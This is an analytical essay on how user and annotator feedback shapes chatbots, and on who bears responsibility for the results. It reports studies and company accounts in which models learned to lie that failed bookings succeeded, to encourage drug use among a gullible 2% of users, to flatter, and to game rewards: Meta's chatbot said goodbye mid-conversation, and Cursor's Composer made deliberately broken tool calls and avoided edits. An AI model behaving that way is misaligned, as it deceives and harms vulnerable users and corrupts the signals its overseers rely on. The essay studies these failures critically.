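In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public for rules instead of ratings. About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements of principle for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The first model showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, and the two did about equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics.

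The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It does not show that the breadth of the panel caused the improvement, because the wording of a few principles might have caused it regardless of who wrote them. The experiment also left out everyone outside the United States. It had little effect on Anthropic's products at first, when the company took one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3.

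Taking part in training does not guarantee any influence over it. If a company hires Kenyan annotators but tells them exactly what counts as a good answer, it gets their labour without necessarily getting their views. Companies that want a wider range of judgements have to let a wider range of people help write the instructions.

### Whether a better service is payment enough

One objection is that users get something back. OpenAI tells them that training on their content makes its models more accurate and better at solving their problems. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng calls this a "virtuous cycle", in which a product attracts users, their data improves it, and the improvement attracts more users. Many people also use chatbots for free.

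The objection works fairly well against a demand for money. If a million free ratings replaced a $500,000 data contract, each rating would be worth 50 cents, and probably less because users' ratings are noisy. Paying people for their ratings would hardly be worth the trouble.

The argument that users benefit from improved models works less well against a demand for consent. A user who opts out gets the same improved model as everyone else, so she does not receive the improvement in exchange for her data. A company could reply that she is a free rider, since the models might be worse if everybody opted out. That is a fair reason to ask her to share, but it does not show that she has agreed. Feedback also does not always improve the service, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

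The terms on which people give feedback also matter. *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* (Chu, 2021) describes users as supplying data and receiving a benefit, but with little practical choice and no standing to negotiate. The companies' terms support this description. Anthropic may use consumers' feedback "without any obligation or other payment", and consumers may not use Claude to develop a competing product. Google users who turn off "Keep activity" lose the connection between Gemini and some other apps, such as Google Workspace.

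By default, OpenAI trains its models on conversations from ChatGPT Plus subscribers but not on data from its business customers, though both pay for the service. If a better model were full compensation for data, businesses would have no reason to expect different treatment. Businesses have trade secrets to protect, but individuals also have information they want to keep private.

For annotators the objection fails completely, because they cannot pay their rent with a better chatbot.

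### Annotators who follow bad instructions

People can have claims against a company and still have duties to others. An annotator depends on the company for her income and safety, but the people who will use the model also depend on her, if only slightly. Whether she is to blame for a harm depends, as usual, on how much control and knowledge she had.

Suppose a contractor tells an annotator to prefer whichever reply is more likely to keep the user talking. She sees isolated pairs of replies and does not know how the company will use her choices. If lonely people later become dependent on the chatbot, she is a small part of the cause but is not to blame.

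Suppose the contractor tells her to prefer replies that discourage sick people from seeing a doctor. She knows enough to see that this is wrong, so her responsibility now depends on how free she is to refuse. Wilson, Mair and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34. An annotator who would lose her only income has a partial excuse for complying, though she should still report the instruction if she can do so safely. An annotator with good pay and other job offers has much less excuse.

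Protecting annotators therefore makes it fairer to expect something of them. A company can expect annotators to speak up about a harmful instruction if it pays them properly and lets them refuse tasks, but it has little right to blame them for obeying if it dismisses those who refuse. An annotator who clicks without reading breaks a duty to work honestly, but if her daily target leaves no time to read, the people who set it deserve more of the blame.

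Mühlhoff thinks that users, too, can be exploited and still be complicit in harm to others. He calls their complicity involuntary, which makes it a poor basis for blame but is compatible with the collective responsibility he assigns to them. A grievance against a company doesn't entitle a user to harm other people. A user who learns that a company trained on her private chats without her real consent can complain, leave or campaign against it, but she should not take revenge by teaching its chatbot to give dangerous advice to strangers.

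## How far user feedback can steer a system

A user who tried to corrupt a chatbot by herself would probably fail, because millions of other ratings would outweigh hers. This weakens the case for giving users duties, since nobody can have a duty to steer a system she cannot influence. But experiments and companies' own reports suggest that some users have far more influence than others. A group's influence depends on its size, how unusual its conversations are, and whether other people's feedback counteracts its own.

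### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

Much of the worry about training on users' reactions goes back to an experiment that Williams and colleagues published in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on those rated especially good or bad, then had the new version talk to more simulated users. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

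They tried this in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded support for it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to go about it.
- In booking conversations, users asked for something like a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.
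- In advice conversations, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to guess users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were.

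Before this training, the chatbot behaved well, apart from giving some bad advice and often agreeing with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers because their method can only reinforce answers the chatbot happens to try. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

### Why 2% of users were enough

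The researchers doubted that most people in a therapy conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so they tested that setting again with two kinds of user. Some were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and rewarded harmful support, and the others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or over-dependent, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them to take drugs, while it advised everyone else properly. This still happened when the background information did not say that they were gullible.

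The formula from the worked example of the loop shows why such a small minority can matter. Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers is harmful. Gullible users approve of 90% of the harmful answers and 50% of the sound ones, while everyone else approves of 10% of the harmful answers and 70% of the sound ones. If the chatbot cannot tell the two groups apart, harmful answers get an average approval of 11.6% and sound ones 69.6%, so training nearly eliminates the harmful ones.

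If the chatbot can tell gullible users from the rest, training works on each group separately. Among gullible users, harmful answers have a 40-point advantage. With β at 0.05, one round multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(0.40/0.05), or about 3,000, and the share of harmful answers they get rises from 0.1% to about 75%. The size of the group does not enter this calculation, though in real training it would matter somewhat, because a rarer group supplies fewer examples.

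These users have some power over the system, but that is a poor reason to assign them a duty. Their ratings mainly affect the answers that they and people like them receive, and these users are the least able to see what they are rewarding. Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general.

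### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage in two ways. First, they mixed standard safety data into each round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that relied on those tests could have thought it had solved the problem. The tests were weak evidence anyway, because the scores often didn't change after the harmful training, and didn't change at all when only 2% of the users were gullible.

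The second safeguard was a separate AI model that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting it produced a subtler fault. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered people away from booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter caught most harmful conversations in the therapy and political settings, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones the filter missed.

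A judge model that read the training conversations could spot the open encouragement of drug use. But normally only the company that trains a chatbot can run that check, since outsiders have neither the conversations nor the ratings. Users who wanted to know whether their feedback was teaching a chatbot to exploit somebody would have to rely on the company to check.

### What happened with real users

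The simulation does not show how many real people give such ratings. The researchers told their simulated users what to reward, and they concede that the advice setting, in which harmful choices turn out well, is unrealistic. They did not run the experiment on people because of the cost and the ethical problems. Real users might also complain publicly or leave, which the simulated users could not do.

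Meta has since tested a milder version on the public. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained a model to predict these hearts and used the prediction as a reward. They compared three versions of a chatbot, which gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, as judged by reward models built on annotators' work. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

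Hearts increased by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Because hearts are rare, a 28% increase means about 280 more per million messages. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. But the helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one.

The chatbot also learned to exploit the feedback. People often give a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the version with the highest weight used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%. It sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta wants people to keep chatting, so this drop is evidence that nobody there had planned it.

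Nobody reported manipulation like that in the 2024 experiment. Meta kept its rewards for helpfulness and safety and limited how far the model could drift, and it did not report a search for harm to particular kinds of user. The experiment therefore supports the claim that users' reactions change a chatbot and invite reward hacking, but it is weak evidence about whether a real chatbot would learn to target vulnerable people. One warning sign is that the model that predicted hearts sometimes marked down justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Another is that when Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to disempower the user.

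Meta's test also shows that some users can influence a system more than others. People looking for company or encouragement gave many of the hearts, and a chatbot trained on those hearts may also become bubblier with someone who asks about tax. Meta could have reduced this effect by counting hearts only in conversations where warmth was appropriate.

### A coding model that users retrain within hours

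Cursor takes the feedback loop much further with Composer, the model that writes and edits code for its users. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of automatic tests. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

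In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the company published no margins of error. But the first two measures reflect what programmers want better than a heart reaction does, since someone who keeps an edit has usually found a use for it.

Composer learned to game its reward too. It uses tools to do its work, such as reading a file. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because nobody could mark it down for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

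Jackson and colleagues admit that constant retraining gives a model more chances to cheat, but argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, but a programmer who needs working code will notice that something is wrong, so each attempt at cheating "essentially becomes a bug report".

Their own examples give this only limited support. The company says it caught the excess of questions by monitoring, and does not say that users had complained. In both cases the fault lay in how Cursor turned reactions into rewards, which users cannot see. The bookings in the 2024 experiment show what can happen when people also cannot check the work. A programmer can often run the code within minutes, but a traveller may not discover that she has no ticket until she reaches the airport, long after she thanked the chatbot. The argument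 is therefore fairly good for faults that users notice quickly and care about. It is much weaker for a security hole in code that otherwise works, because the user will keep the edit and the company will count it as a success.

Users may also be checking less. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026, valuing Cursor at $60 billion (凤凰网, 2026, *Cursor更名Grok Build*), and the product became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Its new window lets one person run dozens or hundreds of AI agents at once, and nobody can read that much code closely. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes verification as the growing bottleneck in such work. Cursor expected that, as tasks got longer, people would give feedback less often but on a finished result, which could make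 that feedback more reliable if they really examine the result.

The sale also shows a limit to users' influence. Cursor's customers had helped improve Composer several times a day, but that gave them no say in who would own it.

### Organised groups

People who coordinate can steer a system much more than people who rate alone. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group has to be to influence what a program learns. In their simplest case, a company trains a program to classify data, such as freelancers' résumés by skill. Group members add the same small marker, perhaps unusual formatting, to their résumés and label them with the skill they want. They succeed if the program learns to assign that skill to any résumé with the marker.

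For a program that learns perfectly from its data, the success rate is at least

1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

Here α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already carries the marker. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that other data supports a different label. The group only has to outweigh the other people who use the same marker, which is easy if very few do.

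In the worst case, where Δ is 1, a group that wants to succeed 90% of the time needs about 0.01% of the data if one in 100,000 ordinary résumés carries the marker, and about 9% if one in 100 does.

Real programs learn less perfectly than the theory assumes, so the researchers tested it on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times. One person acting alone had little influence, but fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. When members could change only the text, not the label, it took a few hundred.

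This is the same pattern as with the gullible 2%. A small group can strongly influence how a chatbot handles an unusual kind of input, but changing its everyday manner is harder because the group competes with everyone who uses the chatbot normally. Hardt and colleagues found that a group succeeds more easily when the competing signal in the data is weak. The organised group in the earlier example, which supplied 5% of the ratings, had an easy task because ordinary users liked agreeable and candid answers equally.

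Suppose instead that ordinary users approve of 70% of agreeable answers and 60% of candid ones, and that a group of critics approves of every candid answer and rejects every agreeable one. If the critics supply 5% of the ratings, the approval gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.5, and one round of training at β = 0.05 raises the agreeable share from 50% to 71% instead of 88%. To cancel the gap, the critics would have to supply one in every 11 ratings, or about 91,000 out of a million. That would take a large campaign, but it might be possible for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

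Later research has looked at whether groups could do this outside a laboratory. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of how predictions and people influence each other, mentions strategies for getting underrepresented artists more exposure on music services and for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studied playlists and found that changing one has little impact, but that many listeners together can promote an artist while other people's recommendations stay largely the same. Such a campaign is easier to defend morally than one that makes the service worse for strangers, because it barely affects anyone else and fans who add a song they like are using the service sincerely.

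Coordination can matter more than size. In *Sync or Sink* (2025), a group that made up 0.25% of the population and got 10% of its changes wrong did better than a group twice as large that got 40% wrong. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) points out that groups campaigning on the same platform may unknowingly hinder or reinforce one another. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) also expects an old problem of collective action, that each member may be tempted to leave the work to the others.

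Some experiments assume more participation than an organiser could count on. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) trained a language model to recommend books, using data from 85,238 readers, to test whether a campaign could help less popular authors. In its simulated campaigns, 80% of the readers who mainly enjoy very popular books took part. A real campaign would probably reach at most a small fraction of them.

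Users can also influence a system maliciously. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few people can use feedback to plant content in a language model, and that this content then reaches all of the model's users. A saboteur with that much influence deserves blame for the result as well as the attempt, whereas a malicious rater whose single click changed practically nothing deserves blame only for the attempt.

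### Whether feedback matters less than it did

Companies now train chatbots partly on text written by other models and on judgements that AI models make by applying written principles. If user feedback is becoming a small part of training, users are less responsible for how the chatbots behave.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three small language models, using versions their developers had released from each stage. The models first learned to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and in the third stage they learned from choices between pairs of answers. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before the third stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Learning from preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model,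 the biggest rise on a test of agreement with users' opinions came after the third stage, during training that rewarded answers a program could check.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may bear more responsibility for sycophancy than people's preferences do. That strengthens the argument from control, since users do not choose the example answers. But it does not rule out a role for the people who gave feedback, because in all three models' data the preferred answers leaned further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. Much of the example text also came from larger models that had learned from preferences, so raters may have influenced chatbots they never used. Yang and colleagues also studied fixed training recipes for small models, whereas the danger in the 2024 experiment came from repeated training on fresh ratings.

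The result is also compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, because whether rewards favour agreement depends on whose preferences a company collects.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, and found large differences between collections of feedback. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection by Anthropic, whose workers imagined they had written the requests, and 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture different values. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, people in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. The groups saw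 different questions and had different instructions, so differences between the people themselves may not explain the contrast. Still, it suggests that a company can get feedback that favours agreement less by changing whom it asks and how.

Replacing people with written principles does not eliminate sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward a small model according to values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, the people who write the principles can cause sycophancy even without user feedback.

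Users also know things that AI judges miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had models revise the faulty answers with and without this feedback. A large model fixed 89% of the problems with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model fixed 53% and 26%. When only the revision with feedback solved the problem, a strong AI judge comparing the two revisions chose the correct one in just 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

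This may explain why earlier work, such as Liu, Zhang and Choi's, found users' feedback less useful on complex questions, since an AI judge might have overlooked the improvement. The figures from real conversations are rough because the researchers counted a problem as fixed if a revision did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has seen the request. The automatic scores on these conversations also agreed only weakly with a human check. In a cleaner test, with errors the researchers had planted, feedback still raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 43% to 78%.

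User feedback still matters because companies can learn from it that an answer failed, which they often cannot learn from synthetic data. OpenAI still called its thumbs signal "often useful" after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Ratings matter much more at some companies than at others. At Cursor, users' reactions drive each new version, while a provider that trains mainly on synthetic text could ignore them almost completely. A general duty to rate well would therefore demand the same effort from people whose ratings have very different effects.

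### Which users have power, and whether they know it

A user's surest influence is over her own chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before her question made the models agree inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often. A user who can read and edit what a service stores about her can learn something about this influence and reduce it, for example by deleting a note about her political views.

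A user's influence over other people's chatbots is hard to judge. Her rating of an ordinary answer is one of millions, but her rating of an answer to a rare kind of question may be one of a few hundred. If 100 people rate answers about an obscure illness, one careless thumbs-up shifts the approval rate by a percentage point. Someone who knows the subject therefore has more reason to rate carefully here than in an ordinary conversation. But she cannot see how many others have asked, and the company's reward model may apply what it learned from different conversations.

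Few people seem to think about how user feedback steers a system. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what users say about flattery by ChatGPT. Users named training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05% of the discussion. Many suspected a business decision to keep people engaged, and a few thought users had shaped the behaviour together.

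*Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that ChatGPT's feedback buttons invite each person to respond alone and discourage discussion among users. People who might have formed a group therefore do not find out that others have noticed the same fault. In the study's survey of ChatGPT users, 84% of respondents said they had submitted feedback, so at least the people who take part in such surveys are willing to contribute. They mostly reported performance problems and seldom raised social or ethical concerns, although OpenAI had asked for feedback on risks and harms.

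Organised groups have a better chance of knowing how much they can influence a system. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) argue in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that a group needs to estimate its effect before it acts, because its members may take risks by altering their data. They developed ways to make this estimate from data that the group can observe. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends such estimates to groups that know only part of what other groups are doing. These methods suit a platform with public reviews, where anyone can count the ratings. Chatbot users cannot see other users' ratings or how much weight the company gives them, so even a well-run campaign would involve some guesswork.

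Business customers may soon be best placed to steer a system through feedback. Cursor said in March 2026 that it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a firm with 50 programmers had its own version, trained on their reactions, each programmer would supply about a fiftieth of the feedback and could discuss the results with colleagues. Their employer could reasonably ask them to review the model's code before accepting it, and tell them that their choices would train the version their colleagues use.

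## How far a system changes its users

Users can steer a system with their feedback, but the system may also change how they judge it. This matters for responsibility because a user can hardly judge an answer well if earlier answers have shifted her standards without her noticing. It also matters because companies treat users' approval as evidence that a product is good for those users. Experiments show that AI systems can change people's judgements, sometimes for the better. It is much less clear whether these changes last and whether they affect later training.

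### A bias that grew on its way round

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the system's effect on its users in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. The main experiment had three stages.

First, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. That rate fell with practice, from nearly 57% in the first block of trials to about 52% in the rest.

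Next, the researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups. It called 65% of them more sad. The network was able to judge the faces well, since it was right 96% of the time when the researchers trained it on correct answers. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. If answers depend little on the faces, a program can predict them best by choosing the more common answer more often. When the researchers used random answers, 53% of them "more sad", the network called every group more sad, but it did not exaggerate the same slight bias when the answers were accurate. Users' ratings of chatbots are noisy too, although a chatbot learns from them in a different way.

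In the third stage, 50 new people judged 150 groups alone and showed almost no bias, calling 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged another 300. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in about a third of the cases where the two disagreed. Their first answers also drifted towards the network's bias. In these, they called 56.3% of the groups more sad on average, and 61% in the last of six blocks. Because they gave their first answers before seeing the network's, they could not have been copying it and must have learned its bias.

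The bias grew from three percentage points to 11 in a single pass. If each further pass also multiplied the bias, it would keep growing until it reached some ceiling. But the researchers stopped one step short of a complete loop, because they did not train a new network on the third group's answers. They also did not test how long the bias lasted.

### Why the network had more influence than people

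Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people instead of the network. These people saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces on their own. They judged 54.8% of them to be more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's share. When 50 other participants saw these answers, the share they judged more sad barely changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%. The people who replaced the network had reproduced the bias without magnifying it, and it was apparently too weak to spread further.

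Two more versions tested the effects of the answers and their label separately. Some participants saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and others saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both groups ended at about 55%, compared with 61% for those who saw the network's answers correctly labelled. The label had a particularly strong effect on how often people changed their answers after a disagreement. They did so in 11% of disagreements with human answers labelled as human, but in 32% when they believed the human answers came from an AI.

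An accurate system can improve people's judgement through the same influence. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, and worked with three programs in turn. One program overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and people's own estimates became two points more biased when they worked with it. When they worked with an accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5.

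Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. A user who thinks she has resisted a chatbot's bias may therefore be wrong, and she cannot correct for an influence she does not know about.

The last experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before briefly viewing a series of the generated photos and 38% afterwards. A control group that viewed abstract patterns instead of the photos showed no such change.

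### Advice about a quarrel

People often ask chatbots questions that, unlike those about faces and dots, have no correct answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied personal advice. The researchers tested 11 leading models on more than 11,000 questions and statements, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and included only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

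The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read either an affirming or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

| Compared with people who got criticism | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
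| Belief that they were in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to say they would return to it. They often described it as "objective" or "fair", and the flattery had a stronger effect on those who considered their adviser objective.

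Telling people that they were dealing with an AI did not reduce its influence on them. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it was from an AI trusted the source less, but the reply changed their judgement just as much. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, the AI label increased the influence. The different tasks may explain the different results, since people may expect a machine to be good at averaging faces but not at judging a quarrel. A notice reminding users that they are talking to an AI would probably not protect them.

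Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore be due to criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by using a second AI model to remove affirming language from its replies. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where flattery could do some harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

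People who used the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. But they did not feel better understood by other people or become more humble about their own opinions. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others.

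In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Another of the team's experiments, with 1,099 people, qualifies the results on quarrels. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used a flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used a neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This makes it more likely that criticism produced part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Cheng and colleagues asked whether people felt in the right and would try to make up, not whether they blamed the other person.

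A difference of 0.19 on a seven-point scale is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow over a year. But the effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or unusual trust in AI, so the problem is not limited to the vulnerable users a chatbot might learn to target.

The chatbots in this study also forgot each conversation, whereas many real chatbots now remember past ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice on five consecutive days. People who used personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. Personalisation can therefore change what people tell a system, which the system may then learn from.

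Users seem to form some habits very early. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), which analysed real chat logs, people keep bringing new kinds of request to a chatbot but settle after a few sessions on two to four ways of expressing them. Their first conversations were also closely associated with how they wrote later and whether they kept using the chatbot. A company that trains on data from long-standing users may therefore be learning partly from habits they formed with an earlier version of its model.

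### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence outside the laboratory by classifying 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Changing a habit or losing a skill does not count on its own. For example, someone who relies on GPS may no longer be able to navigate by the stars, but she can still go where she wants.

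The researchers could seldom tell a person's real values from a chat log, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, the potential to distort a person's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

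There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

Users' ratings reflected some of these harms but not others. In a separate collection of rated conversations, users gave well below average ratings when they seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, often because they had come to regret it, but above average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs. People can mark a chatbot down for harm they notice, but someone who now believes in a plot against her may thank the chatbot for uncovering it. If a company uses thumbs-ups to train its chatbot, this feedback may teach it to mislead people in ways they do not notice.

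A company can weaken this connection by not using the ratings directly. The Anthropic reward model sometimes scored disempowering answers above others, but when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to requests designed to provoke such answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little.

The ratings are also limited as evidence because they apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more candid replies. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this, but so could users becoming more willing to confide in Claude. Personal conversations may also have become a larger share of the ratings because better models gave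 people fewer technical failures to complain about. The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether anyone changed over time.

### Coevolution and shared delusions

Two frameworks describe how people and AI systems might change each other. They organise existing evidence and suggest what to look for, but they don't show how often such changes happen.

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new field to study how people and algorithms continually influence each other. It focuses mainly on recommender systems, but notes that language models trained on human feedback have a similar loop.

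One example is a simulation of predictive policing. A program sends officers to the districts with the most recorded crime, the officers record more crime there because that is where they are, and so the program sends them back. The records become increasingly distorted even though nobody in the simulation commits more crime than before.

A chatbot's ratings could change simply because some users leave. Suppose that out of 100 users, 60 prefer agreeable answers and 40 prefer candid ones. If half of those who prefer candid answers leave, 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%, prefer agreeable answers. The ratings would shift towards agreeable answers even though nobody had changed their mind. A change in ratings is therefore poor evidence by itself that a system has changed its users.

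*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fast loop within a conversation could reinforce a false belief, a process it calls bidirectional belief amplification. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees because it adapts to what she writes and tends to validate it. She becomes more certain and says so, and the chatbot bases its next reply on her greater certainty. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

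In one simulation of 300 conversations about a worrying event at work, one copy of an AI model played the user and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that a chatbot can adapt to a paranoid user in unhelpful ways, but it cannot show how a real person would respond.

Two of the paper's authors have met similar cases in British mental health clinics. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the conversations that could distort beliefs escalated. Still, Dohnány and colleagues say that many aspects of their proposal are speculative and that they do not know how common the problem is.

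### Whether anyone has observed the whole loop

Researchers have studied the links of the loop separately, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions change a system | Meta's test of "love" reactions; OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update | How much each signal counts at most companies |
| The system changes users' judgements | Experiments by Glickman and Sharot, Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues | Whether the changes last |
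| Changed users give different feedback | A rise in feeling understood, found by Ibrahim and colleagues | Whether long use alters ratings of the same answers |
| The company trains on the changed feedback | Regular retraining at companies such as Meta and Cursor | Public records that connect it to changes in users |

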